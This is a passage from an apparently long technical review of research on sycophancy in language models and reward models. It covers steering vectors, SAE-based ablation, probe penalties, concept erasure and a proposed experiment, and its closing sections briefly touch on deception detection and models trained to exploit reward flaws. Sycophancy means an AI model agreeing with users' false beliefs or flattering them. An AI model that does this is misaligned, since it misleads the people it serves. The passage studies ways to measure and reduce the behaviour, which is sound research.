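| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Gemma's probes worked almost as well on the other kind of conversation, but Llama's did much worse. The factual and opinion steering vectors were also similar in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama (−0.11).

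For Llama, steering with separate vectors for facts and opinions reduced sycophancy more than steering with a single combined vector. With the combined vector, the lowest sycophancy rates without too many unclassifiable replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. With two vectors, each at its own strength, the rates were 9% and 7%. The experiments didn't test whether steering also made the model reject true claims, because the user was always wrong about the facts and the opinions had no correct answer.

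### Does steering reduce sycophancy or all agreement?

A steering vector that makes a model disagree with everything would also reduce sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests for this by presenting Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics. For example, the model is being sycophantic if it agrees with a user who thinks cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, with a user who thinks the opposite.

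Testing only one side of a question can make a stable preference look like sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it consistently preferred books.

Buchan asked for each response 20 times, with a prompt that told the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. The steering vector was the difference between two averages at layer 8:

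v = average(x when disagreeing) − average(x when agreeing)

Adding αv to the activations, with α = 2 in the main test, reduced agreement by 89% on the seven topics where the model had been agreeing with both sides. Agreement with well-established facts also fell, by 14% in one analysis and 20% in another. The model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round and that vaccines don't cause autism.

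The vector therefore reduced agreement in general, but much more on sycophantic topics. The model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often before steering, so Buchan concluded that the push towards disagreement wasn't uniform.

Buchan's data may not rule out a uniform push. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of agreeing with an opinion and a 99.9% chance of agreeing with a fact. Twenty responses can't reliably distinguish these rates. Subtracting 5 from the log-odds of both lowers them to 11% and 87%, which are relative drops of 88% and 13%, close to what he observed. The real statements varied more, but a uniform push could explain much of the difference if the model was surer of the facts. Buchan notes that his measure of sycophancy may partly reflect how shallow the model's agreement is.

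The vector was also a stronger intervention than ablation. At α = 1, it moves the average agreeing activation onto the average disagreeing one, and at α = 2 it moves it twice as far. This resembles the oversized probe penalty that made the toy reward favour contradiction. At α = 1, the model still agreed with 78% of the correct facts and 33% of the sycophantic statements.

Buchan also found that the activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions. Their overlap was 0.15, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 when he split the same activations at random. But the steering vector pointed about equally into both regions, which is unsurprising because he calculated it from agreement and disagreement without distinguishing the two kinds of agreement.

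Replacing the casual prompt with a neutral one was simpler than steering and worked better. In Buchan's test, this change alone cut agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%, and the model still confirmed every established fact. Adding the steering vector at α = 1 then lowered its agreement with those facts to 70%.

The experiment can't show whether steering makes a model less likely to accept false claims. Six of the seven sycophantic topics were matters of opinion, such as tea or coffee, and the model already rejected clearly false claims more than 94% of the time. The experiment is also mainly a study of one model, since the method barely worked on Mistral-7B, where it reduced agreement on sycophantic topics only from 96% to 85%.

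### Can a better vector leave true agreement alone?

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested users who were right and users who were wrong, and their steering was more selective. On Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for agreement with false claims changed the rate of such agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers they tried. The largest effect on either of the other two behaviours they measured, praise and agreement with true claims, averaged 1.0 point. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7.1 and 0.6 points.

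However, these tests steered the model toward sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues had kept only questions the model could answer, so it almost never agreed with false claims before steering, and there was little sycophancy to reduce. Steering added sycophancy without affecting agreement with true claims, but removing sycophancy that a model has already learned might have different side effects.

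They also tried a harder set of questions based on TruthfulQA, without removing the ones the model couldn't answer. Before steering, 49.8% of its answers agreed with the user's misinformation and only 6.2% agreed with a true claim. Steering along the direction for agreement with false claims affected that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. But agreement with true claims could have fallen by at most 6.2 percentage points, because it was already so low.

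Differences in the examples used to calculate the vectors probably explain much of the contrast with Buchan. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared agreement with false claims against everything else, including agreement with true claims. This gives the vector a component for correctness, which comparing agreement and disagreement doesn't reliably do. A developer choosing SAE features to ablate would also need examples in which the model agrees with users who are right. Without them, the developer might select features for agreement in general.

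### Does the model still accept good corrections?

A model that never changes its answer avoids giving in to users, but it also ignores users who are right. In the conversations that Genadi and colleagues used, the user expresses the same doubt whether the model's first answer was right or wrong, so the model should sometimes reconsider.

They steered the attention heads where their probes had detected sycophancy most accurately, and compared this with a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful and not to agree with incorrect statements. They reported how often each model abandoned a right answer, but not how often it corrected a wrong one after steering. The fourth column of this table gives an estimate of that second rate, based on their other figures.

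| Model and change | First answer right (%) | Right answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers corrected, estimated (%) | Second answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, unchanged | 52.4 | 40.7 | 24 | 42.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, prompt | 62.8 | 40.7 | 29 | 48.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, heads steered | 54.8 | 34.4 | 39 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 51.8 | 51.7 | 25 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompt | 58.5 | 37.5 | 28 | 48.2 |
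| Llama-3.2-3B, heads steered | 51.2 | 25.0 | 22 | 49.3 |

Unchanged Gemma's first answer was right on 52.4% of all questions. Its second answer stayed right on 59.3% of those, or 31.1% of all questions. The second answer was right on 42.6% of all questions, so on the other 11.5% the model must have corrected a wrong first answer. That is 24% of the 47.6% it had first got wrong.

Steering doesn't seem to have stopped either model from correcting its wrong answers. Gemma abandoned fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones. Llama abandoned about half as many right answers as before and corrected slightly fewer wrong ones. This is the most encouraging evidence in these studies that steering can reduce sycophancy without losing accuracy.

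Steering looks less impressive when compared with simpler changes. On Llama, the prompt brought the accuracy of the second answer to within about a point of the accuracy with steering. A random vector applied to Llama's heads also reduced the share of abandoned answers, from 51.7% to 42.7%, so about a third of the improvement may not depend on the direction. On Gemma, a random vector made the problem slightly worse.

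The gains were smaller on other questions. On MMLU, steering lowered the share of right answers that Gemma abandoned from 52.0% to 44.4%, but on ARC, a set of science questions, the share fell only from 52.4% to 51.5%. For Llama, the prompt worked slightly better than steering on MMLU.

The location of the steering also mattered. A probe on the layer's running total of activations detected sycophancy in Gemma with up to 99.6% accuracy, but steering there hardly helped. The most informative attention heads attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's apology, while other heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. Buchan suggests that individual heads may separate sycophantic from factual agreement, and that the distinction weakens when the model adds their outputs together. If so, an SAE trained on attention head outputs might isolate sycophancy better than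 one trained on the running total.

### Retraining selected parts of a model

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used SAEs to decide which parts of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to retrain. They trained a probe to detect sycophancy from the SAE features, then used the SAE's decoder to translate the probe's weights into weights on individual dimensions of the model's activations. They selected about 3% of these dimensions and retrained only the model weights connected to them, using answers that didn't go along with a user's false belief.

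The SAE therefore helps choose what to retrain, but no features are ablated. The retrained units are individual activation values, like those Marks and colleagues could not interpret when they tried SHIFT without an SAE.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with a probe trained directly on the activations. This table shows how often each model preferred a sycophantic answer to a neutral one.

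| Model | NLP research (%) | Politics (%) | Philosophy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unchanged | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE probe | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, direct probe | 50.3 | 86.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unchanged | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAE probe | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, direct probe | 79.9 | 92.2 | 69.6 |

Both versions became much less sycophantic about research and philosophy but more sycophantic about politics, although the paper's discussion lists politics among the tests that improved. On a separate test of whether a model accepts delusional statements, the SAE version got worse for both sizes of Gemma. Its score rose from 2.90 to 3.30 for one and from 3.00 to 3.43 for the other.

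The scores near 50% are hard to interpret. A model that ignores the user's views might choose the sycophantic answer half the time, but so might one that chooses at random because retraining damaged it. A test of ordinary accuracy could distinguish the two, but the published tests all measure sycophancy, and none measures whether the model still agrees with users who are right.

### Penalising sycophancy during preference training

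An experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire is closer to reward modelling, because it changes how a language model learns from comparisons. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one without a separate reward model. The preference margin, which is how much the model favours the chosen answer, plays a role like the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers.

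Training OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, on about 125,000 comparisons made it noticeably more sycophantic. Qwen3-32B had written the chosen answers, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had written the rejected ones. Yet a language model acting as judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the comparisons, and more often in the rejected answers than in the chosen ones.

This is probably because Qwen3-32B is far more sycophantic than Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo learned from subtle differences between their answers. If reward models learn in the same way, they could become sycophantic from comparisons where no annotator visibly rewarded agreement. Editing the data would then be a poor way to reduce sycophancy. When Fel and colleagues used a sycophancy direction to find and remove 30,000 comparisons, sycophancy fell only slightly.

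They had more success with a penalty on how much the preference margin depends on that direction. They calculated the direction by comparing the model's activations when it gave in to a challenge with its activations when it kept its answer. The penalty is

λ × average(ν²), where ν = (slope of the margin along the direction) × (strength of the direction in the activation)

Apart from its sign, ν is the same estimate that attribution patching uses to rank features for SHIFT. If the slope is 0.5 and the strength is 3, ν is 1.5. With λ = 0.3, the penalty for that example is 0.3 × 1.5² = 0.675. Training lowers the penalty by making the margin depend less on the direction, but the model can still represent sycophancy. Ablation would remove the direction from the activation.

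With this penalty, the model was about as sycophantic as before preference training, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks was about as high as after ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data also reduced sycophancy, but only by losing some of the gains from training, much as a lower learning rate would.

These results are promising, but the experiment used no SAE, and it didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong. It measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer after a user said the answer was wrong. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, even when its first answer was wrong. The benchmarks cover tasks such as school mathematics, so they wouldn't show whether a model rejects valid corrections.

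The direction may also contain information about correctness. For one run, Fel and colleagues used only conversations that began with a correct answer, so every example of giving in also ended in a wrong answer. This mixes agreement with correctness, as in the two-coordinate example. The steady benchmark scores suggest the penalty did little general harm, but they can't show whether the preference margin relies less on correctness when a user objects.

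### Do SAEs work better than simpler methods?

Most methods that reduced sycophancy in these studies used averages or probes instead of SAE features. Vennemeyer and colleagues chose the simple method of subtracting two averages, partly because of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. They cite it as showing that this method steered language models better than SAEs and about as well as supervised probes.

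AxBench compared general steering, so it doesn't show whether an SAE could separate sycophancy from correctness more precisely. O'Brien and colleagues compared the two approaches on sycophancy itself, and neither was clearly better. On the smaller Gemma, the SAE version was less sycophantic than the direct version on all three sets of questions. On the larger Gemma, it did better on politics and philosophy but worse on research, and it accepted delusional statements more readily, scoring 3.43 against the direct version's 2.20.

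The reported accuracies for detecting sycophancy are inconsistent. In some passages, the direct probe scores 100% and the SAE probe 93–100%, while in others they score about 60% and about 80%, respectively. The comparison therefore can't show which probe detects sycophancy better.

Accurate detection doesn't guarantee a good intervention. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs in which the type of bird always matched the background, then penalised its reliance on the background. Worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they used a direction calculated from averages, compared with about 80% when they used one taken from a probe. This is a reason to rank sycophancy features by their effect on the scores, as SHIFT does.

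SAEs may be more useful for finding a problem that nobody has named. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, and in the training set every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain while no other patient did. The classifier could therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

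The researchers trained an SAE on the image model's activations and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 120 features that best separated the two groups. Without mentioning drains, they asked it to identify features that were not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung. It picked out drains, along with heart-monitor leads, text on the images and image borders. They used these features to build a set of directions and penalised the classifier for relying on those directions.

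The ordinary classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. The penalty raised accuracy to the level of the balanced-data classifier, and above it in several versions. The method is similar to SHIFT, but it uses a language model as the judge and a training penalty instead of ablation.

However, the test still relied on drain labels. To turn the selected features into directions, the researchers used 600 X-rays with equal numbers of patients in all four combinations of disease and drain. The language model didn't see the drain labels, but assembling this set required them. The researchers also needed drain labels to choose the settings, because they used worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

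## What experiment would settle the question?

A decisive experiment needs a reward model that has learned to reward agreement as well as correctness, features to ablate that were chosen without knowledge of the test results, and a test that measures the two preferences separately. Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed below, though researchers have tried many of its parts.

### Earlier training sets rely on a stock phrase

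Three studies have deliberately linked agreement to correctness in a reward model's training data, all using the phrase "Yes, you are right." *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds it to the chosen answer 80% of the time and to the rejected answer the other 20%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) adds it to part of a dataset of real comparisons, then tests the reward model on two versions of a clean set, one unchanged and one with the phrase added to the rejected answers.

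*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the closest precedent for this proposal. In its prompts, the user suggests an answer that may be right or wrong, and the preferred response is always the correct one. The researchers added a phrase to 80% of the preferred responses when the user was right, and to 20% of the rejected responses when the user was wrong. Their method tries to identify which parts of a text's representation depend on the unwanted cue, and trains the reward model only on the other parts.

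They then varied how often the phrase appeared in the test data. The lowest accuracy was 63% for their method and 47% for an ordinary reward model. Random scores got 49%.

Like the biographies, these datasets are a weak test because a developer could fix the problem by deleting one phrase. In a better test, the only way to tell that an answer agrees with the user would be to compare its claims with the user's.

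### The proposed data

The researchers collect factual questions with one correct answer and at least two plausible wrong ones. The answers are plain statements of similar length, without words like "yes" or "actually" that show whether they agree with the user. As Fein and colleagues did, they keep only questions that the model gets right when the user suggests no answer. They apply this filter to the underlying language model, before any reward training.

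In the ambiguous set, which is used for training, the user always states the correct answer. The test set has four kinds of comparison. The last two columns show the gap between the correct and wrong answers' scores under the toy reward (2 points for correctness and 3 for agreement), before and after a perfect ablation.

| Comparison | User's belief | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Gap before | Gap after |
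|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right | California | California (agrees) | Georgia | 5 | 2 |
| User wrong | Georgia | California | Georgia (agrees) | −1 | 2 |
| Neither agrees | Georgia | California | South Carolina | 2 | 2 |
| No belief | None | California | Georgia | 2 | 2 |

The balanced set has equal numbers of "user right" and "user wrong" comparisons and covers all four combinations of a right or wrong user and an agreeing or disagreeing answer. The "neither agrees" comparison measures the preference for correctness alone, because both answers contradict the user. If the reward model adds a bonus for agreement to a bonus for correctness, the reward gap in this comparison should be the average of the "user right" and "user wrong" gaps, (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. A different result would mean that the two preferences interact, for example because the reward model treats agreement with false claims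 as a separate concept.

How the prompts express the belief matters for the baselines. Half should state it in its own sentence, such as "I think it's Georgia," and half should make it part of the request, as when a user asks for comments on a paragraph about Georgia's peaches.

With 500 pairs for each kind of comparison and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points

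The 95% margin of error is about 4 points. The difference between two methods can be measured more precisely because both judge the same pairs. If they disagree on 10% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. Worst-group accuracy is biased downwards because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If the true accuracy were 70% in all four groups, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 68%.

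These calculations account only for the choice of questions, so the researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several random seeds for both the reward model and the SAE.

### Two reward models

The researchers train one reward model on the ambiguous set. This training may not make it sycophantic, since the underlying language model can already answer the questions correctly. Someone who takes no part in choosing features should test the reward model for sycophancy on a separate balanced sample. If it scores the correct answer higher when the user is wrong, there is no sycophancy to remove and the researchers need a different model.

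The other reward model should be an existing one trained on real preferences, so that its sycophancy comes from ordinary training data rather than an artificial dataset. AllenAI-Llama-8B is a good candidate because it strongly favoured both correct answers and agreement in Fein and colleagues' tests. The researchers would rank its features on ordinary comparisons, without checking which users were right.

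The experiment should also vary how users express their beliefs. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured the user's mistake slightly more often when the user applied more pressure, for instance by asking "Are you sure?"

### Choosing the features without seeing the results

The researchers train SAEs on each reward model's own activations. This is feasible, since Song and colleagues trained an SAE for every layer of a reward model. The choice of training tokens also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that their SARM reward model scored about two points lower when they trained its SAE on individual tokens instead of whole-sequence activations.

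Next, the researchers estimate each feature's effect on the score gap using only the ambiguous set, and fix the cut-off for the list in advance. At least two judges then decide which features to remove, without knowing any test results.

*Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) automates this judgement by prompting a language model with a description of the feature and its top tokens for a "yes" or "no" on whether the feature relates to sycophancy. That is too little information here, because the token "California" doesn't show what the user believed. The judges should see whole conversations and decide whether the feature depends on the user's belief.

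The experiment could also test whether judges need examples from outside the ambiguous set. One group would see only conversations in which the user is right. Another group would also see the same questions with the user's belief changed, but without labels showing which belief is correct. These two conditions are the hard and relaxed forms of the problem that SHIFT addresses.

The researchers record the chosen features before opening the test set. They then ablate those features, keeping the reconstruction error, and measure the results before and after retraining the final layer on the ambiguous set.

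### What to measure

The main results are the accuracy on each of the four kinds of comparison and the lowest of those four accuracies. The researchers should also report the score gaps, since accuracy alone can hide the kind of damage seen in the toy reward.

Testing on a general benchmark such as RewardBench2 would reveal other unintended damage, provided the researchers report each subject separately. Fein and colleagues accepted an average loss of less than 5 points, which is a generous limit because only about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

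The researchers should also use the edited scores to select answers and train a language model, since reward models are used for both. Fein and colleagues tested selection for length bias by generating 64 answers to each maths problem and choosing the one with the highest score. Removing the length direction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. A sycophancy version would measure how often the chosen answer confirms a false belief and how often it rejects a true one.

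### The baselines

Each baseline requires different information, so a fair comparison has to take this into account.

| Method | Must know the cue in advance | Needs examples of users known to be mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | No | No |
| Random features | No | No |
| Deleting the user's belief | Yes | No |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | No |
| Deleting a direction, or LEACE | Yes | Yes, to separate agreement from correctness |
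| Probe penalty | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Retraining on balanced data | Yes | Yes |

When the user's belief is in its own sentence, deleting that sentence before scoring will be very hard to beat. Both the "user right" and "user wrong" comparisons become "no belief" comparisons, so the belief can't affect the score. Ablation could show a clear advantage only where the belief is part of the request, as in Mohsin and colleagues' example, "My doctor told me X, is she right?"

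Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that explains the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that in the greatest-common-divisor experiment, most prompts asserting that the user was correct reduced sycophancy, though some wordings worked badly. The method is a direct alternative to SHIFT because it doesn't require finding mistaken users.

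Retraining on balanced data shows how well the reward model could do with the right labels. Such data may be easy to produce. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes a short extra round of training on artificial examples. Afterwards, models repeated users' opinions up to 10% less often on questions with no correct answer, and large enough models stopped accepting wrong sums.

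The probe penalty comes from Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They also found that a model's apparent preference for one answer on film reviews depended on which option came last, so the proposed test should randomise the order of any options.

Methods with an adjustable strength need tuning on the same data. For example, Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence from Skywork-Qwen-8B. The correlation between the model's preferred confidence and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength, but fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength.

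#### Linear erasure

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is a more thorough way to remove a concept than deleting a single direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can detect a concept better than a constant guess if, and only if, examples with and without the concept have the same average activation. The method makes the smallest change that equalises the averages. For a concept that is either present or absent, the edit is

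x′ = x − s·d, where s = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

Here d is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and μ is the overall average. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The formula uses Σ to estimate how much of d to subtract from each activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a for agreement and c for correctness, each either 1 or −1. LEACE's effect when asked to remove agreement depends on how often users are right in the data:

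| Users who are right | Activation after LEACE | Gap in c, user right | Gap in c, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0, c) | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | (0, c − 0.8a) | 0.4 | 3.6 |

With balanced data, LEACE removes agreement and leaves correctness alone. When users are right 90% of the time, it also removes the part of correctness that agreement predicts, so the correct answer barely outscores the incorrect one when the user is right. On the ambiguous set, agreement and correctness are always equal, so LEACE erases both.

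A variant called SPLINCE avoids some of this damage. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, it removes the concept while preserving the activation's covariance with the label the model should predict. But it can't work on the ambiguous set either, because agreement and correctness have identical labels there. SHIFT avoids the problem by using human judgement about what features mean.

*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting one direction is equivalent to LEACE when activations have an average of zero and vary equally and independently in every dimension. Real activations generally don't meet these conditions, so the experiment should include both methods.

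*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also points out a limitation of LEACE that matters for reward models, which is that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when two groups have equal averages. Suppose three disagreeing answers each score 0, while three agreeing answers score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups average 0, but an agreeing answer scores higher than a disagreeing one in only a third of the pairings. Later layers can also recover a concept nonlinearly, so *LEACE* includes a procedure that erases it at every layer in turn.

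### Building the reward from separate terms

In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (April 2026), Mohsin and colleagues trained language models with a reward that has separate terms for resisting pressure and following evidence, rather than editing a reward model.

Each of their questions comes with an opinion and two passages of evidence, one supporting the opinion and one opposing it. The model first answers using each passage without any pressure. A user then claims authority and asserts the opinion, at one of three levels of pressure. A separate model compares the new answer with the unpressured answer to the same passage. It estimates E, the probability that the unpressured answer implies the new one, and C, the probability that they contradict each other. The terms are:

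- **Pressure resistance:** 1 − C.
- **Context fidelity:** E.
- **Position consistency:** E − C, used only when the passage opposes the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness:** E again, used only for maths and physics.
- **Generic agreement:** the probability that the user's opinion implies the answer, plus 1 if the answer hedges. This term is a penalty.

The total is a weighted sum:

R = α × correctness + β × fidelity + γ × resistance + ε × consistency − δ × agreement

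The following table uses invented probabilities for a physics question where the evidence opposes the user, and sets every weight to 1.

| Answer | E | C | Resistance | Fidelity | Consistency | Correctness | Agreement penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| Gives in to the user | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.85 | 0.05 | 0.90 | −1.55 |
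| Hedges | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 |

Without the agreement penalty, the hedging answer would score 1.1, mostly for not contradicting anything.

The training data had 800 groups of answers, split equally among maths, physics, political science and opinion. Training reduced the effect of suggested wrong answers by about 16 or 17 percentage points in all five models tested on Sharma and colleagues' SycophancyEval tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the sycophancy rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%.

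Removing one term at a time mostly worsened the behaviour that the term targeted. Without the resistance term, the measure of how far answers shifted under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Without the agreement penalty, the measure of generic agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while the other measures barely changed. However, some of the published results need checking, because Llama-3.1's four scores after training are identical for facts and opinions to every decimal place given.

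This reward doesn't fully separate sycophancy from correctness. The correctness and fidelity terms use the same formula, which compares the answer with one the model gave earlier. If the earlier answer was wrong, repeating it earns full marks. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user.

Llama-3.1's results offer some reassurance on that last point. On factual questions where the user's opinion matched the evidence, it kept its position about 98% of the time both before and after training. But the SycophancyEval test used only wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether the models still accepted right ones.

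Because this method trains a language model directly, the fairest comparison is at the end of the proposed experiment. The researchers would train one copy of the model with the decomposed reward and another with the ablated reward model, then test both with users who are right and users who are wrong.

### What each outcome would show

| User right | User wrong | Neither agrees | Most likely explanation |
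|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to the level of balanced training | Stays high | Ablation removed agreement and left correctness |
| Falls | Rises | Stays high | The reward model now favours contradicting users |
| Falls | Rises only partly | Falls | The ablated features also carried correctness |
| Falls to about 50% | Rises to about 50% | About 50% before and after | The reward model had learned only agreement |
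| Unchanged | Stays low | Unchanged | The judges missed some features, or the model has a backup route |

The first outcome would show that ablation can separate the two concepts, but not that an SAE is necessary. To show that an SAE is necessary, SHIFT would have to beat belief deletion on prompts where the belief is part of the request, and beat inoculation prompting everywhere. If LEACE with balanced data did as well, SHIFT would still have an advantage for developers who lack such data. If ablating random features produced the same improvement, the choice of features wouldn't explain the improvement.

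If ablation worked on the specially trained reward model but failed on AllenAI-Llama-8B, that would show that it can remove an artificial preference but perhaps not one learned from annotators. The edited reward model might also pass every comparison, yet a language model trained with it might still be sycophantic. Training might have exploited some remaining preference for agreement, or the language model might have been sycophantic before this training. Training another copy of the language model with the balanced reward model would help distinguish these explanations.

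### When ordinary training would be enough

Samuel Marks would probably expect retraining on balanced data to work best. He has argued that when developers can easily see a problem in a model's outputs, ordinary training usually fixes it better than interpretability does, and he gives sycophancy as an example. This seems right for questions about peaches, since a developer can look up the answers and write as many balanced examples as they need.

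Marks thinks interpretability can help when developers can't collect the right data or can't judge it. For example, if every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy X-ray comes from another, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital, and collecting better data could mean moving sick patients. He also gives the example of a model that may be reporting what people believe instead of what it believes.

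Sycophancy about claims that nobody can check is similar to this last example. The proposed experiment simulates that situation by using questions with known answers and withholding the answers from the people choosing the features. A harder version would use easy questions for training and judging, then test on questions that the judges can't answer but specialists can.

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, ran a similar test with probes. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned "Bob", such as accepting the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit was one too high.

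They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.72 for identifying the true answer, compared with 0.59 for the models' outputs. The outputs reached 0.80 on Alice's version of the hard questions. The models therefore still represented much of the information needed to identify the true answer while giving wrong answers.

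This is encouraging for ablation, which also requires a model to still represent correctness when it favours something else. The probes generalised best in the middle layers, while in later layers they sometimes matched the model's wrong output. But "Bob" is a single word that a developer could delete. A version of the experiment for reward models would need to replace it with the user's belief.

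### Other tests that researchers have proposed

Hua and colleagues suggested using SHIFT to improve a probe that detects deception. They said that success in a setting studied by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025 would be conclusive evidence that SAEs are useful in practice. Marks has proposed measurement tampering as a test case, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a benchmark for it. Some of the benchmark's examples have trustworthy measurements and others have no reliable labels, which matches the relaxed form of the problem.

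No SHIFT result seems to have appeared for either test. Detecting deception in a reward model would also raise a separate problem, because a reward model usually scores answers that another model wrote. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes between detecting lies in a model's own writing and detecting them in statements that someone else has supplied. Whether detectors can work on supplied statements is still an open question.

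Hua and colleagues also proposed testing SHIFT on models deliberately trained to misbehave, for example by exploiting flaws in their rewards. They wanted to compare it with linear probes and crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once to find differences between them.

Other methods have made more progress here. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave many copies of a language model different behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes all of them describe what they learned. The paper reports the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark, and the add-on also works on models trained in very different ways. The add-on can't be applied directly to most reward models, which return a number and no longer have the layer that produces words.

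The closest work using SAEs is concept ablation fine-tuning, by Casademunt and colleagues. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. According to Marks, removing unwanted concepts during this training made the models up to ten times less misaligned, while they still learned to write the code. The same technique could remove features for the user's belief while a reward model trains on the ambiguous set, so it would be worth adding to the proposed experiment.
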